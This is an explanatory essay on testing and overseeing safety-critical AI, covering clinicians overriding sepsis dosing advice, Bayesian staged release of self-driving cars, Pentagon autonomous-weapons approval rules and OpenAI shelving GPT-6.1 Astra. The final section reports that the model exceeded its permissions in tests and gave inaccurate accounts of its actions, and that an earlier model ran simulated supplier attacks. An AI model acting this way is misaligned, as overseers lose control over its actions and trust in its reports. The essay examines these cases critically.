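Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation presented as an AI system's and said whether she would stop a machine that was about to give those doses automatically. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerous overdoses or underdoses.

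The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations (95 percent interval, 75 to 91 percent). The study's abstract gives 92 percent, but that includes cases in which a doctor didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reasonably expect that a senior doctor would usually have rejected the recommendation. The doctors also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations.

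These conditions favoured the doctors. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and each doctor chose her own doses before seeing the AI's. The researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. On a busy ward, a doctor who sees the recommendation first may never work out her own doses.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked longer at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong, so explanations may not help much as a safeguard. Two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse argued for it.

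A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, but a system that has passed a demanding test should give unsafe advice much less often. Suppose its advice is unsafe in 100 of 10,000 cases, and doctors respond as they did in the experiment. They would stop 83 of the unsafe recommendations and let 17 through. They would also stop about 2,870 safe ones, so only about 1 in 36 of their interventions would prevent unsafe treatment. After a few months, many doctors would probably intervene less and stop fewer than 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations. Hospitals could check for this by occasionally inserting a dangerous recommendation into a simulated case.

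Doctors can also improve on bad advice without rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave its advice on six complex decisions to 228 American critical-care doctors. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time. If they had always followed it, they would have done so 31.8 percent of the time.

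That is good news about the doctors, though they still missed the best treatment in more than 40% of decisions. It also shows how one overall pass can permit too much, since a hospital that looked only at the average would have let this system advise on complex cases, where it did worst.

### Safe miles and the people on the road

Philip Koopman, an American specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to staged release when it means sending out cars with nobody at the wheel and using their safe miles to justify further release. He argues that such testing is itself unsafe, and that collecting the evidence in phases doesn't fix this.

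Given the American death rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, a self-driving car ten times as deadly as the average driver would still have about a 90 percent chance of driving its first million miles without killing anyone. A company that expanded its fleet on the basis of that record would be relying on luck, and the people on those streets would have carried a risk that nobody had justified to them.

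Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, accept that nobody can demonstrate a very low accident rate before a car is in wide use. They argue that a company can start with less confidence, because the first few cars will drive only a short distance. It needs enough confidence for the next stage, and safe operation in that stage provides some of the confidence for the one after.

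Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of an assessor than an ordinary Bayesian calculation, which needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor can seldom defend a complete prior, but may be able to defend a single statement such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses this kind of statement for self-driving cars. The conservative method takes that statement and assumes the worst about the rest of the prior.

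In a simplified version for the triage assistant, let θ be the service's confidence, before the test, that the assistant never makes a fatal error. If it does make them, let its rate be q, and write x for 1 − q. After n clean cases, the chance of at least one fatal error in the next m cases is:

(1 − θ)·xⁿ·(1 − xᵐ) / [θ + (1 − θ)·xⁿ]

The service doesn't know q, so it uses whichever value makes this chance largest. A high rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low one probably won't kill anybody in the next stage, so the worst value lies in between. After 300 clean cases, the results are:

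| Size of the next stage | Highest risk of a fatal error if θ is 95% | If θ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 casualties | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 300 casualties | 1.3% | 17% |
| 3,000 casualties | 3.6% | 40% |

A short first stage is quite safe even on the worst assumption if initial confidence is strong, but more than ten times as risky if it is weak. The calculation also assumes that the real casualties resemble the simulated ones and that errors are independent.

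The Bayesian method is useful because it lets a company state the risk of the next stage before anyone takes it. But it can't supply the initial confidence it starts from, and Bloomfield and Rushby's doubt about AI systems applies directly to that confidence. Small stages limit how many people a dangerous system hurts before someone finds out, but they don't reduce the chance that the system is dangerous, and some of the people hurt may never have agreed to take part. Keeping a medic or a safety driver in charge during the early stages answers more of Koopman's objection than any calculation does, provided that the supervisor catches the mistakes.

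### Who decides for weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets American policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior Pentagon officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

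The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new limits on developing these weapons.

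On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The update's scope may matter as much as its strictness. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system. Under a narrower definition, such software might avoid the review because a person still fires the weapon.

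The Pentagon is trying to approve anti-drone weapons faster. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a press release reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes an October 2026 memorandum on these weapons. Officials must treat delay as a risk, reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, and grant conditional or temporary approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. Anyone who refuses a request must document the reason. The armed services won't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk.

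Temporary approval sensibly matches permission to limited evidence, and delay can kill soldiers. But for a weapon that relies on machine learning, much depends on what counts as a material change, since retraining can alter its behaviour while the hardware stays the same. Officials will also face more of these decisions soon. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

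### A release that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and its reports of what it had done weren't always accurate. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

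Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A test that measured only how many tasks the model finished could have made it look like the better product.

OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how often the model would misbehave with real users. A developer has a reason to hold back a model that exceeds its permissions in a test, even if the test is somewhat unrealistic. The UK AI Security Institute took a similar view of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which carried out a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 percent of its runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the institute's warning that the model's awareness of the simulation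 could have affected its behaviour. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, with safeguards that the institute had left out of its tests. So a bad result in a simulation led to different permissions for two related models, and outsiders can't easily check whether the difference was justified. OpenAI built the model, chose the internal tests, set the passing standard and decided that the model had failed to meet it, whereas a pilot who fails a simulator check can't decide for herself whether to keep flying.
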